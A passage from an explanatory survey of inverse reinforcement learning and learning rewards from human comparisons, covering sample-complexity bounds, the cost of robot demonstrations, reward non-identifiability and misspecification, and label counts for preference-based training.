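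Later work makes more use of the demonstrations without moving the learner around. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) puts the expert's recorded steps into the memory the inner algorithm learns from, and also uses the expert's actions when estimating future reward. On four simulated walking and running tasks, the learner reached 70 per cent of the expert's performance between 2.13 and 18 times as fast as a maximum-entropy method. The speed-up could be different for the remaining 30 per cent, which those figures don't cover. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes an inner loop that uses offline reinforcement learning, which is designed for fixed datasets, to keep the search near states the expert visits. Both approaches assume that the expert's data covers the parts of the task that matter.

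A learner can also avoid the inner loop by learning the long-run value of each action directly and extracting a reward from the differences. Swamy and colleagues object that such values mix the expert's preferences with how the environment works. The learner puts effort into modelling the environment only to subtract it again, and the extracted reward may be inconsistent if the demonstrations come from several environments.

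### How many samples the theory requires

Besides computation, the method needs enough data to identify a reward. Researchers have proved bounds on how much data is needed for problems small enough to list in a table, but those bounds count different things.

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) studies problems with n states and a finite set of actions. The learner has to estimate from observed trajectories how actions lead from one state to another, then find a reward under which the expert's policy is the best one by a clear margin. For some problems of this kind, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to n log n, though others may need fewer. Going from 1,000 states to 10,000 multiplies n log n by about 13.

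Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a more ambitious goal. Since many rewards can explain the same behaviour, they ask for the whole set of rewards that do. Their learner has a generous form of access, in which it can pick any state and ask both what the expert would do there and where an action would lead. Even so, the number of samples must be at least of the order of

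(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a trajectory. The estimated set must be within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Doubling H multiplies the bound by eight, and halving ε multiplies it by four. When there are many states, doubling S roughly quadruples it. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate apart from logarithmic factors, so choosing samples more cleverly can't improve it much in this setting.

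Access to any state on request is unrealistic for a street. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, drop that assumption and study fixed recordings and ordinary exploration. For fixed recordings and a small ε, the number of recorded trajectories their method needs is, up to logarithmic factors,

H⁴ S C\* log N / ε²

C\* measures how poorly the recordings cover the behaviour used to judge the reward, and log N measures the size of the family of rewards the learner must estimate at once. If the learner can explore for itself, A replaces C\*. Apart from log N, these rates resemble those for ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the inverse problem is "no harder" in this sense.

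The exception can be large, because log N can be roughly as big as S. A task with 1,000 states could need up to about 1,000 times as many samples as the comparison suggests. Their lower bounds show that part of this increase, a factor equal to the smaller of S and A, is unavoidable when the learner has to recover the full set of rewards. Log N can be much smaller when prior knowledge restricts the possible rewards, as a short list of well-chosen features might.

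These polynomial rates are consistent with the exponential worst case for the inner loop because they grow with the number of states. If every sequence of turns leads to a different state, that number grows exponentially with the length of the trip.

### What demonstrations cost in practice

Research on robot arms helps show how much human work demonstrations take, because researchers have recently recorded many by *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely. *RoboDojo* (2026) includes 1,800 two-armed demonstrations of 18 tasks on three types of robot. Four operators recorded 100 demonstrations per task by moving a "leader" arm that a matching robot arm copied. The recordings total 17.91 hours, an average of about 36 seconds each, and people inspected every one for quality.

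Recorded hours understate the labour of collecting demonstrations. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* that a teleoperation session took two people, one of them a trained operator, and yielded 14 minutes of footage per person-hour. At that rate, RoboDojo's 17.91 hours would have taken about 77 person-hours, not counting inspection. Lee and colleagues obtained 38 demonstrations per person-hour, or about one every 47 seconds with two people working. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports a similar figure of 48 seconds per demonstration, including the time to reset the scene, so 150 demonstrations took about two hours.

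Lee and colleagues also measured how much this labour helped. They trained a robot with human-like hands on four pick-and-place tasks, such as putting a bottle into a container, and ran 112 trials of each resulting policy.

| Training data | Demonstrations per task | Person-hours | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 10 | 1.05 | 18.8% |
| Teleoperation | 30 | 3.16 | 34.8% |
| Teleoperation | 50 | 5.26 | 47.3% |
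| Converted human video | 50 | 0.93 | 35.7% |
| Converted human video | 100 | 1.87 | 51.8% |

After more than five person-hours of teleoperation, the robot failed more than half the time at simple tasks. Videos of a person doing the job by hand gave a similar success rate with about a third of the labour. *RoboPaint* (2026) reports that a person works faster than a remote-controlled robot, by a factor of 2.57 for picking up and placing an object and up to 5.33 for more complex tasks. But the person-hours in the table don't include the computation needed to turn human video into robot video, and the models that do this conversion were trained on teleoperated demonstrations.

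Cheaper operators are another option. *COBALT* (2026) used cloud-based teleoperation from smartphones and other ordinary devices to collect more than 7,500 demonstrations, totaling more than 50 hours, in five days from over 50 inexperienced people in nine countries. The platform trains operators and automatically filters out poor demonstrations, since low-quality data can cancel the saving. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) estimates how many demonstrations from weaker operators are as useful as one from a stronger operator, and uses this to calculate the pay ratio at which a team should be indifferent between them. On its two simulated tasks, pooling strong and weak operators increased the number of demonstrations needed, so the number of demonstrations is a poor measure of cost unless it accounts for who gave them.

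### Learning from trips that people were making anyway

Google Maps had a much cheaper source of demonstrations, because its users were already driving. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* used de-identified trips from a two-week period, after removing those with loops, poor location data or unusual length. This left 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation, on a road network with 200 million states.

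The researchers didn't have to pay anyone for demonstrations, but training the final driving model took 1.4 GPU-years. To reduce computation in the inner loop, they used maximum-entropy calculations only for the first few steps of each route and an ordinary shortest-path search for the rest. Using maximum entropy for ten steps made training 70 per cent faster than the full maximum-entropy method and produced slightly better routes. Compressing the road network made training another 2.7 times as fast. Such shortcuts require a fast, exact planner, which is available for road networks but not for controlling a robot hand.

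The researchers compared the learned reward with a hand-written one, which added manually tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the predicted travel time. Worldwide, the best route under the hand-written reward exactly matched the driver's in 42.8 per cent of cases, and under the learned reward in 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they tested only in a smaller set of cities, the relative gain was 24.1 per cent.

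Much of this improvement came from the size of the reward model. In the nine test cities, the hand-written reward matched 42.7 per cent of driving routes and a learned linear formula matched 45.5 per cent. The largest model, which combined a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment, reached 50.3 per cent. Those adjustments can correct for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned from drivers to cancel the penalty, whereas a designer would have had to find the gate. However, matching drivers' routes exactly is only indirect evidence of what they wanted, and the researchers accept that their model will have learned some rewards that don't reflect users' preferences.

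### Copying the demonstrator instead

Lee and colleagues used their demonstrations to train policies directly, without inferring a reward. The simplest way to do this is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded state. It has no inner loop and needs no practice in the environment. When the demonstrations are plentiful and the task resembles them, it can be enough. Swamy and colleagues gave every method 25 expert demonstrations and knew from earlier work that plain cloning would match the expert on their standard control tasks, so they had to replace some of the learner's actions with random ones to make the tasks hard enough to separate the methods.

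A cloned policy's mistakes compound. Suppose a cloned cart has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step, and an error takes it somewhere its owner never drove, from which it never recovers. On average, it spends about 5 steps of a 100-step trip off course, and about 19 steps of a 200-step trip. Doubling the trip's length nearly quadruples the steps lost, the T² growth described earlier, because an early error spoils every step after it.

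Practice in the environment can teach a learner to leave room for errors. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a three-row track where the learner must stay out of the bottom row. The expert always drives along the middle row, and a clone copies that. A learner that has practised knows it sometimes slips down a row on the second step, so it moves up a row on the first, and a slip then leaves it in the middle. Its actions differ from the expert's, but it still stays out of the bottom row as the expert does.

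A team can also repair a cloned policy with more human work. For *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026), researchers recorded 200 demonstrations of about 1.5 minutes each and trained a robot on them. An operator then had to watch the robot work and take over in unfamiliar situations, which produced 50 corrections of about 2 minutes each. These corrections make up roughly a quarter of the 400 minutes of recordings.

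Copying also produces no reward that can be reused for new trips, and Google Maps needed one because its users request so many different destinations. The system can compute the reward for each road segment once, store it, and run a fast search for each request. A policy has to specify the right turn for every combination of current road and destination. As a table covering 200 million road segments, it would have 200 million times as many entries as the reward.

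## What demonstrations leave undetermined

An inferred reward can be reused on new trips, but demonstrations usually fit many rewards. Two rewards that fit every demonstrated trip equally well may lead to different routes on the next one. The learner must also assume how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and extra demonstrations do not correct a wrong assumption.

### Many rewards fit the same trips

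The owner's choice of route A on Map 1 shows only that a is at least 0.2 and b is at least 5/3, the same limits that hand tuning gave. A thousand more trips along route A would not change them. The choice of route D on Map 2 raises the lower limit on a to 0.45 but does not change the limit on b, because neither route on that map passes close to anyone.

The demonstrations set no upper limits, since the owner never accepts any lawn or any close pass on these maps. Values of 50 and 400 fit as well as the true values of 0.5 and 4. Suppose Map 3 offers a 16-minute route with no lawn or people and a 10-minute route with three close passes. The owner would take the first, because the second is equivalent to 10 + 3 × 4 = 22 minutes. A cart that settles on b = 1.7 would treat the second as equivalent to 15.1 minutes and take it. A cart that settles on b = 400 would detour for more than six hours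 to avoid one person.

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere also fits the demonstrations, because every behaviour then earns the same return and is optimal. The cart's formula excludes this reward by fixing the coefficient on minutes at 1, but a neural network that computes the reward directly has no such restriction. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A rule like this selects a single reward, but the demonstrations offer no evidence that it is the right one.

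The set that Metelli and colleagues estimate, known as the *feasible reward set*, contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. With the time index left out, every reward in it has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − G(s, a)

V gives each state a number, and E[V(s′)] is the average of that number over the states the action may lead to. G is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the rest. The first two terms are potential-based shaping, which never changes the best policy. If V and G are both zero, the reward is zero everywhere. If V is zero and G is 1 for every action the expert doesn't take, the reward subtracts 1 for every turn the owner would not make. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly but is useless on a map the owner has never driven.

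### Mistakes as evidence

A driver who occasionally makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. Suppose the owner chooses routes by the maximum-entropy rule, with probabilities proportional to exp(−cost). On Map 1 they take A about 403 times as often as B and 1,097 times as often as C. The logarithms of these ratios, 6 and 7, are the true differences in cost. So 20a − 4 = 6 and 3b − 5 = 7, which gives a = 0.5 and b = 4 exactly. However, this owner takes a route other than A on only about one trip in 300, so measuring the ratios accurately would take many thousands of trips.

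The calculation works because the formula has only two unknowns. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that when the reward can take any form, even unlimited data from such a driver cannot reveal two kinds of change to the reward. One is potential-based shaping. The other, called S′-redistribution, changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same.

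Recent papers have mostly extended this limit or worked around it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for general state and action spaces, in which rewards for events the expert never encounters also remain free. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an explicit formula for the rewards that fit a noisy driver:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

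Here π(a|s) is the probability that the driver takes action a in state s, and ν can be any function of the state (and of time). Each choice of ν gives exactly one reward. If ν is zero, the reward is the logarithm of the driver's action probabilities, so there is always a reward that favours whatever the driver usually does. To narrow the choice, the paper also assumes that the reward is sparse (mostly zero) or has low rank (combines a few underlying patterns).

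Another approach is to pick one reward by convention, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does with a normalisation rule. This makes the estimate unique but no more likely to be the true reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards produce the same behaviour, the recorded data has the same distribution under both, so no estimator can distinguish them.

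### When the ambiguity matters

For many purposes the learner doesn't need the exact reward. If the cart will only ever drive on Map 1, any coefficients above the two limits will send it along route A. Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless if the only aim is an optimal policy for the same environment. For demonstrations by an optimal expert, their result assumes that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time. This rules out the zero reward, under which the owner would also sometimes take B and C.

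Even on one map, the result applies only to the best policy. Reinforcement learning may fail to find that policy, and then the order of the remaining policies matters. With the true coefficients, route B is slightly better than route C, scoring 16 to C's 17 (lower is better). With a = 0.3 and b = 2, which fit the demonstrations on Map 1 equally well, C is better, scoring 11 to B's 12.

Changes to the environment cause more serious trouble. Suppose the cart can take a main road, which always costs 7, or an alley with a gate that is open half the time. The alley costs 2 when the gate is open and 10 when it is closed, an average of 6, so the owner uses the alley. A reward that swaps these two costs has the same average and predicts the same driving. Then the city repairs the gate, and it is open nine times in ten. The alley's true average cost falls to 2.8, but under the swapped reward it rises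 to 9.2, so the cart switches to the main road.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the chances of an action's outcomes change even slightly, a reward function that fits the old demonstrations can give that action any average reward in the new environment. Their proof uses rewards that depend on which state an action leads to. Making the reward depend only on the state and action removes the gate problem but not the shaping problem. The shaping terms then include an average over next states, so they stop cancelling when the chances change. A short formula such as the cart's rules out both kinds of change to the reward, but this only helps if the formula includes everything the owner cares about.

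The usual way to reduce this ambiguity is to learn from several environments. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour under all possible dynamics is enough to recover a reward, except for its scale and an added constant. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity for maximum-entropy experts. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that full recovery is not always necessary, since a learned reward will transfer if the environments' transition matrices, the tables of where each action leads, are linearly independent.

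For the cart, useful maps force the owner to make new trade-offs. If the owner accepts one close pass to save five minutes, b can be at most 5, a limit that neither of the first two maps could provide. All these results assume that the owner has the same reward everywhere, that the learner knows how each environment works, and that the owner's behaviour follows the same known rule in all of them.

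*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) sets a more modest goal for two-player games than recovering the true reward exactly. It looks for a reward that leads a player to respond to the other roughly as the true reward would. When the learner sees only one fixed pair of policies, exact recovery is impossible in some games, and the modest goal can also be out of reach. Where exact recovery is possible, the error bound gets much worse if players rarely take some actions.

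### Separating values from mistakes

So far the owner has chosen routes well, apart from random slips. But suppose the city paves most of route E on Map 2, so that it crosses 4 metres of lawn instead of 40. Its true cost is now 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 14, less than half that of route D. The owner hasn't heard about the paving and still takes D. A learner that knows the new layout and assumes the owner chose well concludes that 12 + 4a ≥ 30, so a is at least 4.5, nine times its true value.

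To avoid this error, the learner has to work out how the owner makes decisions as well as what the owner wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward together with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner sees only the behaviour, and several combinations explain it:

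| Explanation | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Looks for low-cost routes, with an outdated map | Dislikes delay, lawn and close passes |
| Rote | Drives the same way whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere |
| Literal | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the owner takes, 0 for others |
| Contrary | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the owner takes, 0 for others |
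| Reversed | Treats every reward as its negative, then plans as in the sensible case | Likes delay, lawn and close passes |

Every possible reward is consistent with the demonstrations, because a planner could ignore the reward and still produce the observed behaviour. Whatever policy a machine follows, its return under some reward will fall short of the best return by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

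Researchers often escape results of this kind by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward, known as Kolmogorov complexity, and argue that it does not help:

1. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour can reproduce it with one short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
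2. The rote, literal and contrary explanations each consist of that description plus a few short instructions, so they are close to the minimum length.
3. An explanation that people would find reasonable also has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. It is therefore longer, and a preference for simplicity rejects it.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the reasonable explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language that can briefly express basic operations, such as negating a reward or picking the largest of several numbers, as ordinary languages can. They also argue that counting running time as well as length does not solve the problem. Their proof of this is only a sketch, and for the literal and contrary explanations it requires the planner to read the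 reward's source code.

The third step is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgements about rationality differ between cultures and people, and that one person may change their mind. They add that a long search has found no simple way to infer values from behaviour. This evidence makes it plausible that a reasonable explanation contains information that the behaviour doesn't, but doesn't measure how much.

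The reversed explanation is a problem even if the conjecture is false. It differs from the sensible explanation by only two negations, so the two are similar in length. A small difference in length can still matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. But the sensible explanation is not guaranteed to be the shorter one, since code that picks the worst option is no longer than code that picks the best.

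Observing more maps does not help either, because the rote explanation fits every map. Looking inside the decision-maker might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player who decides to match Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. But anyone reading the code would have to know what its variables mean, and the equivalent problem is even harder for a human brain.

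People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that a learner needs some of these assumptions too. Their argument rules out learning values from only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations, but it doesn't establish how few extra assumptions would be enough.

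### When the model of the driver is wrong

In practice, researchers fix the planner in advance, usually by assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally or makes random mistakes, with worse mistakes being rarer. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods also assume the demonstrator discounts future rewards at a constant rate and is neutral about risk, although behavioural research suggests that people depart from both assumptions.

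The assumption of perfect behaviour is especially fragile. If the owner takes route C once by accident, a learner that treats every trip as optimal must infer that A and C are equally good, so b is exactly 5/3. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner based on the optimality model is not robust to any departure from it. If the learner instead assumes *Boltzmann rationality*, a standard model of random mistakes, the learned reward still has the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator might take any action but takes the best ones most often. The owner who hasn't heard about the paving doesn't meet this condition, because their usual choice is the wrong one.

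None of the standard models can tolerate an error in the discount factor or in the description of how the environment works. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that even a small error of this kind may lead to a substantially different reward, though in 2022 they had presumed the reward would be similar. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1. With even a tiny error in the discount factor, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

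Shaping terms cancel only under the discount factor they were built with. Suppose the learner assumes a factor of 0.98 when the true one is 0.99, and its reward includes shaping with a potential of 1,000 at one junction. Under the true factor, the shaping leaves a penalty of (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10 each time the cart enters the junction, more than twice the penalty for a close pass.

A small error in the observed behaviour can be just as harmful. An owner who very slightly likes driving on lawn and one who very slightly dislikes it will both choose almost at random, so a little noise in the data can lead the learner to infer the opposite preference.

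These are worst cases. A learner that prefers small rewards is less likely to choose a potential of 1,000, and restricting the possible rewards may exclude the bad cases. Skalse and Abate accept this but note that the restricted set must still contain the true reward. Their theorems show that an almost correct model of the driver provides no guarantee, but they don't measure how often real systems go wrong.

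In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues tested many models of human decision-making and found that wrong ones can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. They also give an example where a bias helps the learner infer the reward. A person can move towards one of two rewards, at the risk of falling into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but the learner can use that choice only if it knows the person is an optimist.

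Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the demonstrator's bias from data instead of assuming a particular one. They modeled the demonstrator with a differentiable planner, which gradient-based training can adjust. Learning the planner could give more accurate rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the differentiable planner only approximated an exact planner, and the approximation lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues recommend combining flexible learning with known facts about human biases. Their result may reflect the planners of 2019, but Armstrong and Mindermann's finding that assumptions are necessary would hold even with better planners.

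### Learning from drivers of different skill

Imperfect drivers are more useful when the learner knows how good they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that observes one optimal expert and several weaker ones, and knows an upper limit on how far each weaker expert falls short of the best return.

Suppose a second driver takes route C on Map 1 and route E on Map 2, and the learner knows that C costs at most 8 more than the best route on Map 1 and E at most 3 more than the best route on Map 2. Then 5 + 3b ≤ 18 and 12 + 40a ≤ 33, so b is at most about 4.33 and a is at most 0.525. Combined with the owner's trips, this puts b between 1.67 and 4.33 and a between 0.45 and 0.525. The owner's perfect driving on those maps could not have provided the upper limits.

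Poiani and colleagues show that a weaker expert helps narrow the set of possible rewards only if they behave differently from the best expert, and helps most when they perform almost as well. If the assumed limit on their shortfall in performance is very loose, they add nothing. Estimating the set also takes more samples than with a single expert. The most demanding assumption is that the limit on the shortfall is known, because it is measured using the reward the learner is trying to find.

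Ranking demonstrations requires less knowledge. Brown and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a learner could use ranked demonstrations to do better than its teacher. Suppose nobody has ever driven route A on Map 1. The owner has recordings of three other trips and ranks a nine-minute route that crosses 5 metres of lawn first, route B second and route C last. Preferring the nine-minute route to B means that 9 + 5a < 6 + 20a, so a is above 0.2. Preferring B to C means that 6 + 20a < 5 + 3b, so b is above 5/3. A demonstration of route A would have given the same limits, and A is better than all three recorded trips under any coefficients that satisfy them.

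This works only if the rankings are correct and the reward keeps following the same pattern beyond the recorded trips. If the owner doesn't mind the first 5 metres of lawn, the nine-minute route is the best one, and a cart that takes route A does worse than its teacher.

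## Fitting a reward model to comparisons: the method and the number of labels

A demonstration shows only what the owner chose to do. A comparison can cover a trade-off the owner has never had to make, and it can use the cart's bad trips as well as its good ones. But each answer carries very little information. The number of answers a learner needs depends on which pairs it shows the owner, how it fits the answers, and what information it starts with.

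### The loop

The policy makes trips, a person compares pairs of clips from them, and the system refits the reward model, trains the policy against it, and repeats the process. Repetition matters because an improving policy gets into situations that nobody has compared yet. If the cart's owner had compared only clips of lawns and close passes, the reward model would have no labels covering the flower bed when the cart first reached it. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements.

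The length of the clips also affects how long labelling takes. People need a moment to understand even a very short clip, and beyond that the time they take grows roughly in line with its length. Christiano and colleagues used the shortest clips in that roughly linear range, between one and two seconds. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. When people compare whole trips, the learner must also infer which part of a trip the person disliked. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) describes this as the key challenge when each trajectory yields only one bit of feedback.

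Scores would in principle give more information than comparisons, but Christiano and colleagues found it much harder for people to score clips consistently than to compare them consistently. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better even when a computer supplied exact scores, probably because the scores varied widely in size. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

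### From answers to coefficients

The Bradley–Terry model turns the returns of two clips, R₁ and R₂, into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Equal returns give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 6 gives 0.998. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win a game.

Adding the same amount to both returns doesn't change the predictions, but doubling every coefficient does, since a lead of 2 becomes a lead of 4 and the probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98. The size of the coefficients therefore reflects how consistently the person answers as well as what they want. The cart's formula fixes the coefficient on minutes at 1, which assumes a particular level of consistency.

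To fit the reward model, the procedure minimises the *cross-entropy loss*:

loss = −Σ [μ log P(1 ≻ 2) + (1 − μ) log P(2 ≻ 1)]

The sum runs over all the answers. μ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and ½ if they called the clips equal. An answer adds 0.13 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.88, and 2.13 if the model gave it a probability of 0.12. The procedure changes the coefficients, or the settings of a neural network, to lower the total loss.

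Under this formula, a person almost never gets an easy question wrong, but real people sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, so the model gives each answer a probability of at least 5 per cent.

### Which questions are worth asking

Suppose the learner has narrowed the lawn coefficient a to two equally likely values, 0.5 and 0.4. On Map 2, route D costs 30, and route E costs 32 if a is 0.5 but 28 if a is 0.4. On Map 1, route A costs 10, and route B costs 16 if a is 0.5 and 14 if a is 0.4.

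| Question | Chance of the first answer if a = 0.5 | Chance of the first answer if a = 0.4 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| D or E? | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 bits |
| A or B? | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.005 bits |
| A or A? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

If the owner answers D to the first question, the odds in favour of 0.5 rise from even to about 7.4 to 1. If they answer A to the second, the odds rise to only 1.02 to 1, because they would almost certainly answer A whether or not the value is 0.5. The last column shows how much an answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty, where one bit would remove it entirely. The first question provides about 100 times as much information as the second, although each requires one label.

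Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, call random pairing statistically limited and inefficient when the labelling budget is small. Their best method pairs options by an estimate of how much information the answer will provide. It draws on Swiss chess tournaments, which match players with similar records. On small budgets, it significantly outperformed the other methods they tested.

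*Active selection* means choosing pairs for the information they will provide. Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models to different random samples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. If one model had a = 0.5 and another had a = 0.4, their predictions would differ by 0.76 on "D or E?" and by 0.016 on "A or B?", so the owner would see "D or E?".

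Other rules can go wrong. One option is to pick the pair whose predicted answer is closest to even, but "A or A?" passes that test perfectly. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, look for the pair that will rule out the most coefficients whichever answer the person gives:

maximise the smaller of E[1 − P(1 ≻ 2)] and E[1 − P(2 ≻ 1)]

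Here E is the average over the coefficients that are still plausible. With the exact Bradley–Terry formula, the two terms always add up to 1, so the smaller can't exceed 0.5. Two identical trips reach that maximum. Bıyık and colleagues pointed out this flaw in 2019 and proposed maximising expected information instead, which gives identical trips a score of zero.

Active selection has had mixed results. In some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, it did worse than random selection. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found in *PEBBLE* that it helped a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk but made no difference for two simpler bodies. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) found in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that it helped a robot arm learn to open a drawer but had little effect on some other tasks. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*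 (2025) reported consistent improvements from active selection in numerical optimisation and in training language models.

Experiments often use a simulated judge, a program that computes the true return of both clips and picks the higher one. It answers correctly however small the difference is, but people can't. When Hejna and Sadigh used human judges, the pairs that caused the most disagreement among the reward models often looked identical. They let people skip questions and chose more of the pairs at random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use only pairs that differ in at most two features, which they expect to be easier to judge.

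### Label counts in control tasks

Three studies from 2017 to 2022 show how label counts have changed and how much they depend on who or what gives the labels. The 2017 rows come from Christiano and colleagues, the 2021 rows from the PEBBLE paper, and the 2022 rows from Hejna and Sadigh.

| Year | Task | Labels from people | Labels from a simulated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Standard simulated-robot tasks | 700 | 350 to 1,400 |
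| 2017 | Atari games | 5,500 | up to 5,500 |
| 2017 | New behaviours, such as a backflip | 800 to 1,300 | none |
| 2021 | Simulated walking and running | none | 400 to 1,400 |
| 2021 | Simulated robot-arm tasks | none | 2,500 to 50,000 |
| 2021 | New behaviours, such as waving a leg | 50 to 200 | none |
| 2022 | Simulated robot-arm tasks, after pretraining | 64 to 100 | 200 to 2,500 |
| 2022 | Moving a point or simple arm to a target, after pretraining | 36 to 48 | none |

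In 2017, 700 human labels were enough to train the simulated robots nearly as well as the true reward did. Human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. On Atari games, people often did about as well as a simulated judge that gave 40 per cent fewer labels. On one robot task, people did better than the simulated judge because they had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which was helpful reward shaping. However, each result with human labels on these standard tasks comes from a single training run.

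PEBBLE needs fewer labels for two reasons. Before it collects any labels, it trains the policy with a reward for reaching states unlike those already visited, so the first clips show more varied behaviour. It also recalculates the reward for all stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so the policy can keep learning from it. Teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips took 900 labels in 2017 and 50 with PEBBLE. In both cases, the researchers gave the labels themselves and judged the results from videos, so the comparison is rough. The much larger counts for robot-arm tasks all came from a simulated judge.

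Hejna and Sadigh reduced those larger counts by a factor of 20 by first training the reward model on other tasks. They used MAML, which searches for starting parameters that need only a few adjustments to fit a new task. After each batch of labels, their system starts again from these parameters and fits the model to all the labels collected so far. With 200 to 2,500 simulated labels per task, it reached a success rate near 100 per cent on almost all of six new robot-arm tasks.

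Pretraining used far more labels than it saved on any one task. It covered ten types of task, with 25 variations each and 6,000 simulated labels per variation, or 1.5 million labels in total. A program can produce these labels only if someone has already written a reward function for every variation. The recorded trips came largely from scripted policies that could already do the tasks. The cart's owner would not have such data, though a company with a large library of similar tasks might.

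Using so few human labels also leaves little room for mistakes. When four people each gave 48 labels for the simple arm, results began to worsen once a person agreed with the true reward less than 75 per cent of the time. Hejna and Sadigh also tested policies on a real robot arm, again with simulated labels. Pretraining brought the arm or block closer to its target than PEBBLE did, but the average error was still between 5.6 and 18.8 centimetres, above the researchers' thresholds for success of 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing a block.

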